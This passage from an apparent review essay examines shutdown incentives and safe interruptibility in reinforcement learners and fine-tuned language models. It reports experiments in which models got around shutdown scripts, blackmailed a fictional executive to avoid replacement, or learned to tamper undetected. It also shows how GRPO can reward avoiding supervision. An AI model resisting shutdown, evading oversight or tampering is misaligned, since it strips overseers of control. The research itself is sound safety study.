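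Turner's argument applies less well to agents that plan. MuZero compares moves by the rewards and values its model predicts, so these predictions directly affect its choices. But an agent that pursues predicted points in a board game has not necessarily learned to pursue a higher reward number in its training software.

The dispute also limits what we can conclude from a proof that training creates no incentive for a behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired other goals or a particular character elsewhere in training might still carry them out.

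### Which goals fit the training data?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns some goal, though not necessarily to pursue the training reward. They model this goal as a reward for each state. Their training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's trained behaviour is optimal in the states it visited. In CoinRun, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it.

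They then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or continue. For example, it might continue by entering one of three rooms and staying there forever. Its learned goal assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 40 to shutdown and the three rooms in some order. Shutdown gives its reward once, while a room gives its reward at every step, for a total of ten times the reward when the discount is 0.9. Shutdown is the best choice if its reward is 40, because the best room is then worth 30. Otherwise, one of the rooms is worth 400, and the agent avoids shutdown. This happens in 18 of the 24 possible orders, or three quarters of them.

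The general proof swaps rewards in the same way.

1. Take any compatible goal that favours shutdown.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting.
3. If the discount is high enough, the new goal favours continuing.
4. The new goal also fits the training data, because the agent visited neither state in training.
5. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to at least n that don't.

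At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of suitable states. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. If every compatible goal is equally likely, the trained agent avoids shutdown with at least this probability.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state from its training. The sign of the rewards matters a lot. If the four rewards in the example were −1, −2, −3 and −40, shutdown would be the best choice in 18 of the 24 orders, because an agent that stayed in a room would receive that room's negative reward at every step.

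*Revisiting the shutdown problem* focuses on the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely. Thorstad imagines an agent that finds an unattended albino snake, which it never encountered in training. Under this assumption, a goal that favours stealing the snake is as likely as a matching goal that favours walking away, even if the agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems don't generalise like this, because they learn features such as theft that apply to many situations.

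The assumption that all goals are equally likely treats the learned goal as a table, in which each state has its own reward and training on one state gives no information about the reward in another. A neural network's shared parameters undermine this assumption, as they undermine the safety proof for Q-learning. The n/(n + 1) result therefore doesn't give a realistic probability for a neural agent. Krakovna and Kramar list equally likely goals among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold.

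Rejecting the assumption doesn't show that a network will accept shutdown. The CoinRun agent also generalised from its training, but it pursued the wrong goal. Thorstad agrees that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

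A written instruction pushed all three models in the intended direction, which suggests that they had learned something general about following instructions. There would be little reason to expect this if the models had drawn their goals at random from everything compatible with their training. But the first result shows that a model may resist shutdown when it has a task to finish and no instruction to stop. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained how to let the shutdown happen.

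## Does the distinction matter when language models are fine-tuned by reinforcement learning?

Developers usually fine-tune language models with policy gradient methods, which don't take a maximum over Q-values. This training therefore lacks the mechanism that makes tabular Q-learning safely interruptible. If interruptions lower a model's reward, the model can learn to avoid the situations where they happen, whichever policy produced its training data. The source of the data still affects how much a model forgets and how stable its training is.

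### How PPO and GRPO train a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. A complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, usually receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

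A language model begins reinforcement learning with a policy that already produces fluent text, unlike a Q-table, which starts with arbitrary numbers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists this as a difference from classical reinforcement learning, along with a constraint that keeps the new policy close to the old one so that its language doesn't drift.

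PPO, the actor-critic method that limits the size of each update, compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it:

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token).

It then maximises the average over all tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The advantage A measures how much better the rollout went than the critic predicted. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an update has raised a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, so ρ is 1.25. If A is positive, the clip caps the ratio at 1.2, and raising the probability further on this batch doesn't increase the objective. PPO usually also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning.

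*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the critic. In PPO, the critic is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train because only the last token usually receives a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards r₁, …, r_G:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

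Here std is the standard deviation, and every token in rollout i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where almost all rollouts succeed or almost all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. With eight rollouts, each failure has an advantage of −1 if four fail, but −2.65 if only one does.

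### What "off-policy" means in fine-tuning

Researchers who fine-tune language models use "off-policy" for at least three kinds of data.

- **Stale samples.** Training often makes several updates with one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the rollouts come from an older policy, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how the ratio ρ corrects for this. The DeepSeekMath researchers made only one update per batch, so their data were on-policy in this sense.
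- **Engine mismatch.** One program often generates the rollouts while another computes the updates. Because of rounding, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they use identical weights.
- **Offline preference data.** Some methods train on a fixed collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. People or other models may have written the answers.

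All three describe where the data came from. Q-learning is off-policy in a further sense, because its target doesn't depend on the action the agent takes next, even when a supervisor forces that action. GRPO uses the reward that a rollout received, including the effects of any interruption, even if the rollout is stale. The ratio ρ doesn't remove those effects, because it compares two versions of the model's own policy and leaves out the supervisor.

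In Langlois and Everitt's classification by objective, both PPO and GRPO are therefore closer to learners that adapt to oversight than to Q-learning.

### Eight rollouts

In this invented example, an agent can do a coding task in a workspace where a supervisor watches its commands or in one where nobody does. It always succeeds unless the supervisor interrupts it. GRPO samples eight rollouts, four in each workspace, and the supervisor interrupts two.

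| Workspace | Rewards | Average reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Unsupervised | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.25 |

The mean of all eight rewards is 0.75. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is −0.25 with supervision and +0.25 without it. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the unsupervised workspace, even though it is equally capable in both.

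Under the conditions of Orseau and Armstrong's proof, a Q-learning table would converge to a value of 1 for both choices, ignoring the discount.

Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, changes the averages to −0.58 and +0.58. The division also makes rare interruptions matter more. If a group of 64 has 32 rollouts in each workspace and a single interruption, the averages are −0.016 and +0.016 before the division and −0.13 and +0.13 after it. Interruptions are then 16 times rarer, but their effect on the update is only about 4.6 times smaller.

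GRPO can reinforce avoiding supervision only if the model sometimes does it during training. If the model chooses the unsupervised workspace in 1% of rollouts, a group of eight has an 8% chance of including at least one such rollout, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. A model that almost always works under supervision at the start of training may never sample the alternative.

The penalty for leaving the reference model offers less protection than one might expect. It is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training maximised the expected reward minus β times this divergence, it would multiply the odds of choosing the unsupervised workspace by

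exp( (1 − 0.5) / β ).

With β = 0.04, the coefficient used in *DeepSeekMath*, this factor is about 270,000. Some training omits the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that use tools to solve maths problems.

### Dropping the interrupted rollouts

Developers could discard the two interrupted rollouts before computing the advantages. The remaining six rewards are all 1, so every advantage is 0 and the incentive to avoid supervision disappears.

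This works only if interruptions don't depend on how well the rollout is going. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time in either workspace, and the supervisor stops exactly the attempts that are about to fail. The remaining supervised rollouts have rewards of 1 and 1, while the unsupervised ones have 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean of these six is 0.67, so the average advantage is +0.33 with supervision and −0.17 without it. The update favours the supervised workspace, although the agent does no better there.

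A bias towards supervision can be a problem because the update rewards an agent for having its failures interrupted. An agent stuck on a problem could issue a forbidden command. The supervisor would then stop it, which would remove the failure from its record. Deleting interrupted histories biased the tabular learner through the same selection effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues could safely discard interrupted steps because their interruptions didn't depend on the outcome.

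If the supervisor interrupts failing attempts with a known probability below 1, developers can correct the bias by giving more weight to the failures that remain. For example, if the supervisor interrupts nine in ten failing attempts, each remaining failure counts ten times. This weighting makes the updates noisy, and it can't correct the bias if the supervisor interrupts every failing attempt, because no failures remain to be weighted.

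Excluding only the forced tokens from the update doesn't solve the problem either, because the earlier tokens, including those that selected the supervised workspace, still receive an advantage computed from the rollout's score of 0. MONA would block this credit, but the overseer's approval could still depend on expected interruptions.

In a simulated workspace, developers could let a copy of each interrupted rollout continue undisturbed and train on the copy's reward. In the original example, both copies would succeed and all eight rewards would be 1. If a copy failed, its failure would still count in training. But supervisors interrupt real agents because continuing might do harm, so developers can use this method only where the harm is simulated too.

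### Interruptions in practice

Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires each interruption to replace the agent's action with another that it could have taken, and supervisors rarely interrupt a language model this way.

**Blocked tool calls.** *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI systems, points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which a separate program carries out. If that program blocks the request, the training data still contain the tokens the model wrote, followed by an error message. The block therefore changes the result of the model's action. Even a Q-learner trained on these data would learn that some requests fail under supervision, as Rainbow would have done if it had recorded its proposed moves.

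A limit on time or tokens truncates an episode by ending the rollout before the model has finished. This changes the task, as it did in Möhn's cart-pole experiment. Less abrupt interruptions can also reduce accuracy. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters lost much of its accuracy on competition maths problems when told early on to speed up its reasoning.

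**Overwritten tokens.** A supervising program can replace part of the model's output, for example by inserting the marker that ends its reasoning. This case is the closest to the one in the proof, because the model could have written the marker itself. But the ratio ρ is wrong for the inserted token, because the denominator is the model's probability of writing the marker, perhaps 0.001, when the program inserted it with probability 1. Developers can exclude the token from the update, with the limitation described above.

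### Do trained models avoid shutdown?

If fine-tuning rewards models for finishing tasks, they might learn to continue when someone tries to stop them. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that some models do this in some situations, but researchers disagree about why.

In the best-known result, from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, language models often got around a shutdown script to finish a series of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied a similar set-up with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They ran 1,000 episodes for each version of the instructions and counted any response other than immediately accepting shutdown as non-compliance.

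| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to allow it | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates resistance, because in many of the other episodes the model only tried to submit answers early or save results. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was trying to complete its task under ambiguous instructions, and that the experiment is poor evidence for a drive to survive. In its written reasoning, the model also sometimes mistook the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle.

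A commenter on their post objected that explicit instructions may override the underlying reasoning without removing it. A model might recognise that shutdown would stop it from finishing almost any task, yet obey a clear instruction anyway. It could then resist shutdown in situations that no instruction covered. Nanda's side accepts that models resist shutdown to complete an assigned task, but distinguishes this from a general tendency to preserve themselves. The distinction matters in practice because it affects whether developers can control the behaviour by choosing the task and its limits.

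Other results don't fit the ambiguity explanation as well. Some resistance, mostly from Grok 4, persisted after Palisade clarified its instructions. According to *The Law of Stop*, Palisade's researchers also found that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, most models blackmailed a fictional executive to prevent their replacement, even when they had no assigned goal that conflicted with being replaced. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' distrust of the scenario.

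In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad gives two more reasons to be cautious about Palisade's result: the study used only one task, and nothing harmful depended on it.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents doing programming and computer tasks, then asked seven current models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on three collections of tasks. These rates are far lower than those in Palisade's maths task, though no model complied every time.

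Compliance depended heavily on the signature check. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, the collection with the highest overall rate. The last column shows a separate test in which the researchers hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read. A model should ignore such a request.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
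|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Reasonable doubt about who sent the request therefore explains some of the apparent resistance, but not all of it. In the recorded developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, though Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements don't establish the model's motivation. On the two benchmarks, the models also responded to recorded histories, and their commands weren't executed.

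### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that Palisade's researchers suggested reinforcement learning on maths and coding might be partly responsible. The eight-rollout example shows how this could happen, since a model that gets around an obstacle and finishes receives more reward than one that stops. The suggestion also fits an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires.

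A result from Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, complicates this explanation. They gave each model the same benchmark scores twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement, and asked whether to switch. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended its own system in both roles. Of the 23 models tested, 13 did so in more than 40% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%. A model that answered at random would do so in 25%, but it would recommend the other system in both roles just as often, which the tested models hardly ever did.

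The version of Qwen3-30B trained with reinforcement learning to reason showed the bias in 33% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version also produces more reasoning before it answers, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning reduces the bias. Switching off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 42% to 86% without changing its weights.

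None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training algorithm. The models also differ in their data, instructions and safety training, and developers don't publish all the details. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on the same tasks, interrupt only some of them during training, and compare how often they avoid supervision. Repeating the test with on-policy and off-policy algorithms would show whether the choice between them affects the result.

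### On-policy data and forgetting

The choice of training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can, then measured performance on unrelated older tasks. Performance on the older tasks barely changed as models learned the new skill with GRPO, but dropped substantially when they learned it with supervised fine-tuning.

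Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and pushes the model away from bad ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task.

| Method | Whose answers? | Uses bad answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Little |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The model's own | No | Little |
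| SimPO, a preference method | Fixed data | Yes | Much |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data | No | Much |

The difference came from the source of the answers. This counts against a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, who attributed the advantage of reinforcement learning to negative examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. If it keeps only its correct answers and learns to reproduce their frequencies, it ends up with 75% B and 25% C. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, 0.92, of all policies that always answer correctly. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only the answer C moves the model much further, to a divergence of 2.30.

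The paper proves that policy gradient training converges to the nearest correct policy under idealised conditions, including a finite set of answers and rewards of 0 or 1. Ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different policy. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the score for B at first rises three times as fast as the score for C, because the model samples B three times as often. A model that ended up always answering B would have a divergence of 1.20, still much lower than the 2.30 for a model that always answered C.

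The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The best predictor was the divergence from the old policy to the new one. The theorem concerns the reverse direction, which predicted forgetting slightly less well (93% in the image experiment).

A model can also stay close to the original without on-policy training. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels nearest to the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on answers generated by a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) later found a similar pattern, in which supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

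This could matter for safety because a model can also forget its earlier safety training. On-policy fine-tuning might better preserve whatever habit the model already has, whether of accepting shutdown or of resisting it. Shenfeld and colleagues used language benchmarks that covered knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding, but not responses to interruption. They also didn't test frontier-scale models or methods that collect new data but learn off-policy, so their result doesn't show how a language-model version of Q-learning would behave.

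### Online and offline preference training

Online preference training asks for judgements of the model's latest answers, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of pairs. SimPO is an offline method, and the version in *RL's Razor* minimises

−log σ( log π(better) − log π(worse) − 1 ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. In an invented example, a model gives the better answer 20% of the time, the worse one 30%, and some third answer 50%. The loss is 1.62. If training changes these figures to 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%, the loss falls to 0.13, even though the model now almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged. Online training would sample the third answer almost every time, so a judge could reject it.

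This resembles the extrapolation error of deep Q-learners, but it arises without a maximum in the target. It happens because SimPO's loss doesn't constrain the third answer.

Training on offline data doesn't make a model indifferent to interruption either. If the people who compare transcripts prefer finished work to interrupted work, their judgements penalise the supervised route, just as the rewards do in the eight-rollout example.

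### Stale data without bootstrapping

GRPO has no critic and doesn't bootstrap, so stale data can't produce the runaway value estimates of the deadly triad. Stale data can still make updates too large. Suppose a token's probability has risen 16-fold since the model generated it, and its rollout scored badly, so its advantage is negative. PPO's clip, which GRPO also uses, limits this probability ratio only when doing so would lower the objective. Here it would raise the objective, so the advantage is still multiplied by 16.

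*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* replaces GRPO's arithmetic mean over tokens with a geometric mean, which makes training less sensitive to a few extreme tokens. For four tokens with ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 16, the arithmetic mean is 4.75 and the geometric mean is 2. However, the observed rewards still include the effects of interruptions.

### Q-learning for language models

A few researchers have adapted Q-learning to language models. Implicit Language Q-Learning, which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns token values from stored text and uses them to adjust an existing model's probabilities. To avoid overrating untried tokens, it replaces the maximum over all tokens with an expectile of the values in the data, a kind of average that weights values above it differently from those below it.

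This weakens the indifference to interruption. Suppose an expectile gives a weight of 0.7 to values above it and 0.3 to values below, and the learner has accurate values for the eight-rollout example. After the agent enters the supervised workspace, it continues in half the data, which is worth 1, and is forced to stop in the other half, which is worth 0. The expectile is 0.7, whereas Q-learning would use the maximum, 1, and an averaging method would use 0.5. The agent therefore still prefers the unsupervised workspace, though by less than under GRPO. If the supervisor interrupted 99% of attempts, the expectile would fall to 0.02.

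Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that one can also interpret direct preference optimisation, another offline preference method, as learning a Q-function. Under this interpretation, the model's token scores represent optimal values for a reward function that the preferences imply. This doesn't make the method safely interruptible, because the method fits judgements of complete answers and never computes a target from the best next action. So if a judge dislikes interrupted work, that dislike becomes part of the reward function.

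## What can a proof about a toy learner contribute to safety research?

A proof about a toy learner can define a safety property exactly, show that an agent could have it, and reveal flaws in a proposal before anyone builds it. Such a proof doesn't establish that a trained neural network has the property. Researchers disagree about how useful these proofs are when the systems in use don't satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

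### A shutdown button in three steps

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem of stopping an agent to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. It knows the relevant probabilities and maximises a known utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The researchers looked for a utility function that would

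- make the agent shut down when someone presses the button;
- give it no reason to prevent a press;
- give it no reason to cause one;
- make it build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise leave it pursuing its normal goal.

Giving the agent a fixed score for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose the agent scores 10 points for normal operation and loses 1 point if it disables the shutdown button, which the programmers will otherwise press with probability 0.5. If shutting down scores 4, the agent averages 7 by leaving the button alone and gets 9 by disabling it. If shutting down scores 20, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button.

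Soares and colleagues then examined a version of Armstrong's utility indifference, which adds a correction f:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here U_N is the utility function for the normal goal, U_S is the utility function for shutting down, and a is the agent's first action. The correction makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. This agent provably shuts down on command, and provably won't give up any of its normal utility to change the probability of a press.

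The same small model revealed two flaws. If the agent writes software for construction machines, it won't make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure that they obey the shutdown button. Machines that ignore the button lower the expected value of U_S, but f rises by the same amount.

The other flaw appears with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the formula values both heads and tails at 10, and the agent builds the arm.

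Soares and colleagues treat the shutdown problem as a toy model for understanding incentives. They don't expect anyone to install a shutdown button this way, and they think the eventual theory of corrigibility will probably look nothing like theirs.

### What small models can show

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Orseau and Armstrong's uncomputable agent, for instance, is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently capable agent will resist interruption. An impossibility theorem can also guide design. An agent that reliably accepts shutdown, for example, must violate at least one of the six assumptions in Thornley's theorem.

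Small models also let researchers isolate causes. Q-learning and Sarsa differ in one term of the update, so researchers can attribute a difference in behaviour to that term. They could then change that term in a deep agent and keep everything else the same.

Researchers reasoning about idealised agents have sometimes anticipated what neural agents do. In 2015, Soares and colleagues argued that a penalty for deception would lead an agent to look for ways to deceive that the penalty's definition didn't cover. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues penalised an agent for tampering that was detected, and the agent learned to tamper undetected. But Soares and colleagues argued informally and didn't predict how often this would happen.

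Simple environments can also serve as a minimum safety check. *AI Safety Gridworlds* argues that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a small grid is unlikely to be safe in real safety-critical settings. The paper adds that a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove there are none, and that its grids leave out all problems caused by the complexity of harder tasks. It calls for interpretability research and formal verification alongside testing.

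### Objections and replies

Researchers often choose an assumption because it makes a proof possible, and one that seems harmless may turn out to matter. A commenter on the online essay *Why theorems? A brief defence* imagines a team that proves its training process safe using equations for infinitely small steps. Real training takes larger steps, and partway through, the model reaches a point where a step moves it in a different direction than the equations would. In the same story, contractors might forget part of the training schedule and add it too late. The proof could be free of errors and still describe a different process from the one the team ran.

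The essay's author replies that theorems should start from weak conditions that the real world meets, and that researchers should test those conditions before building further results on them. Another commenter thinks even an inexact assumption can be useful, since a proof of safety in a world with Newtonian physics could be strong evidence of safety in ours, depending on the details.

This defence works best when researchers know how far the simplified model departs from the real system. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for many purposes, and physicists know where it fails. Nobody has a comparable account of how far a deep network's behaviour departs from a tabular learner's.

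A guarantee about the limit of learning may also take effect too late to be useful. Under Orseau and Armstrong's second schedule, the probability of obeying an interruption at time t is 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, this probability takes about 10⁴³ steps (e¹⁰⁰) to reach 99%. With c′ = 0.1, it takes about 22,000 steps, but exploration is slower.

A proof about a toy learner can also give false assurance. "Q-learning is safely interruptible" is easy to remember, but the result doesn't cover a deep Q-learner that records its proposed actions or uses multi-step returns. In the notebook on the cart-pole experiment, Möhn called the possible solutions to the interruptibility problem "still theoretical and not applicable to real-world RL systems".

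The conditions a theorem depends on are explicit in its proof. The results of an experiment with a trained network also depend on conditions, such as the random seeds and training levels, but the experiment doesn't show which of them matter. Still, if a safety argument relies on a theorem, someone has to check that the theorem's conditions hold, and few of the experiments with deep agents have done so.

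The last objection is that proofs may not be the best use of effort. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, observes that modern AI has progressed largely by iterating on performance, without many of the scientific foundations of mature disciplines. One commenter on the essay argues that developers should therefore focus on being able to test and correct systems early and often, because situations will always arise that a proof doesn't cover. Another notes that the blockchain project Cardano, which emphasised formal verification, has not overtaken Ethereum, which moved fast and suffered expensive hacks. That commenter admits that Ethereum's head start might explain this.

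The essay's author agrees that data should refine theories but doesn't want experiments to replace them, and considers theory most valuable if developers get only one or a few attempts at a powerful system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many failures developers can tolerate. Experiments on current systems are usually more informative than theorems about tabular learners when developers can observe a failure and correct it. But if the first serious failure might be irreversible, developers need arguments that apply before it happens, and a tabular proof supplies only part of such an argument.

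### Does tabular theory predict what deep agents find difficult?

Researchers have several measures of how hard an MDP is for a tabular learner. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested whether these measures also predict how hard an MDP is for deep agents. They built a software library, Pharos, that can calculate the measures for MDPs with millions of states. It can also present the same MDP to an agent either as images or as vectors, which are lists of numbers that fully describe each state.

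They used three measures.

- The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, if the agent takes the best route.
- The suboptimality gaps extend the action gap to every alternative, not only the next best action.
- The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead an agent must look to choose well.

The small environments were simple grids and Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid, each with fewer than 100 states. The large ones were versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, with millions of states. Conserva and colleagues trained a DQN in many variants of each environment, using both formats and five random seeds. They then fitted linear models to predict regret from the measures. Regret is the total reward the agent lost during training compared with the best policy, and R² is the share of the variation in regret that a model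 explains.

| Cases included | R² |
|---|---|
| All environments, both formats | 0.09 |
| All environments, images only | 0.3 |
| All environments, vectors only | 0.6 |
| Frozen Lake, both formats | 0.96 |
| Breakout, both formats | 0.92 |
| Freeway, both formats | 0.67 |
| Simple grids, both formats | 0.42 |

Across all the environments, the tabular measures predicted almost nothing, though they predicted much better with vector observations than with image observations. In Freeway, the observation format was the only statistically significant predictor, although the underlying MDP was the same for both formats.

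The DQN did better with vectors in some environments and with images in others. In a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, it earned an average return of 0.98 with vectors and 0.00 with images. In one version of Breakout, it earned 34 with vectors and 50 with images. Conserva and colleagues lacked the tools to establish why, but they suggest that networks may learn poorly from long vectors that describe many separate objects, because networks tend to learn smooth functions.

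The high R² values for single environments are weaker evidence than they look. The study lists six variants of Frozen Lake, so two formats give only 12 average results. A model with four predictors would reach an R² of about 0.36 on 12 random numbers. The overall finding is less likely to be specific to DQN, because PPO's performance correlated with DQN's at 0.81.

Pharos measures difficulty, not safety, so the study doesn't show that safety results fail to transfer. But it does qualify the idea of a minimum check, because a DQN that couldn't learn a 16-square Frozen Lake from images learned Breakout better than a tabular learner did. Failure in a small world therefore predicts failure elsewhere only if the cause is also present elsewhere. An agent that disables its off-switch because this earns more reward is likely to do so in other worlds with the same incentive, whereas one that steps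 on the button because it misreads the grid may not.

### Between a table and a deep network

Some theory allows states to share parameters but keeps the mathematics manageable. In a linear MDP, a known list of d features, φ(s, a), determines both the rewards and the transitions:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′).

A table is the special case with a separate feature for each state-action pair. With fewer features, experience in one state carries over to others. The assumption also removes one source of the instability in the deadly triad. The average target is a weighted sum of the features whatever values the learner currently gives the next states, so the learner can represent it exactly. The two-state example of divergence violates this assumption. Its feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, and A always leads to B, so the formula would make the probability of staying in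 B equal to 2, which is impossible.

Jin and colleagues proved in 2019 that an agent can learn efficiently in a linear MDP, and that its efficiency depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Interruptions should also leave the learner's final values unchanged if it refits its weights by least squares and the remaining data still cover every combination of features. But Conserva and colleagues point out that features satisfying such strong assumptions aren't available for practical tasks.

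A weaker assumption is that only the optimal Q-values are a weighted sum of known features. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved in 2021 that under this assumption, an agent may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if the action gap is large in every state. This is because a space with d dimensions can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so an agent that learns the value of one action may learn almost nothing about the others. The result is a worst case, and many real tasks may be easier, but it shows that a good representation and a clear best action don't together guarantee efficient learning.

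The eluder dimension, a measure that covers more general functions, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each new value cannot be predicted from the earlier ones. According to Conserva and colleagues, it can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network, so it would make ordinary tasks look impossibly hard.

Another approach studies networks with infinitely many units per layer. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, with suitable scaling, training such a network behaves like training a linear model with fixed features. An update in state x changes the estimate for state x′ by

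α · error · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′).

In a table, K is 0 for any two different states. In the earlier example, with estimates of 2w + u in A and 2w + v in B, K is 5 for A with itself and 4 between A and B, so each correction in A changed the estimate in B by four fifths as much. An infinitely wide network has a fixed K that is generally not 0 for similar states, so making a network wider doesn't turn it into a table.

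The fixed kernel K makes convergence proofs possible. In 2019, Cai and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning converges with a sufficiently wide two-layer network. But an ordinary network's K changes as the network learns new features during training, and the theory doesn't cover this.

Direct verification ignores how training happened and checks the finished policy. Suppose a network reads a position x and moves down whenever

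0.5 · max(0, 2x − 1) − 0.2 > 0.

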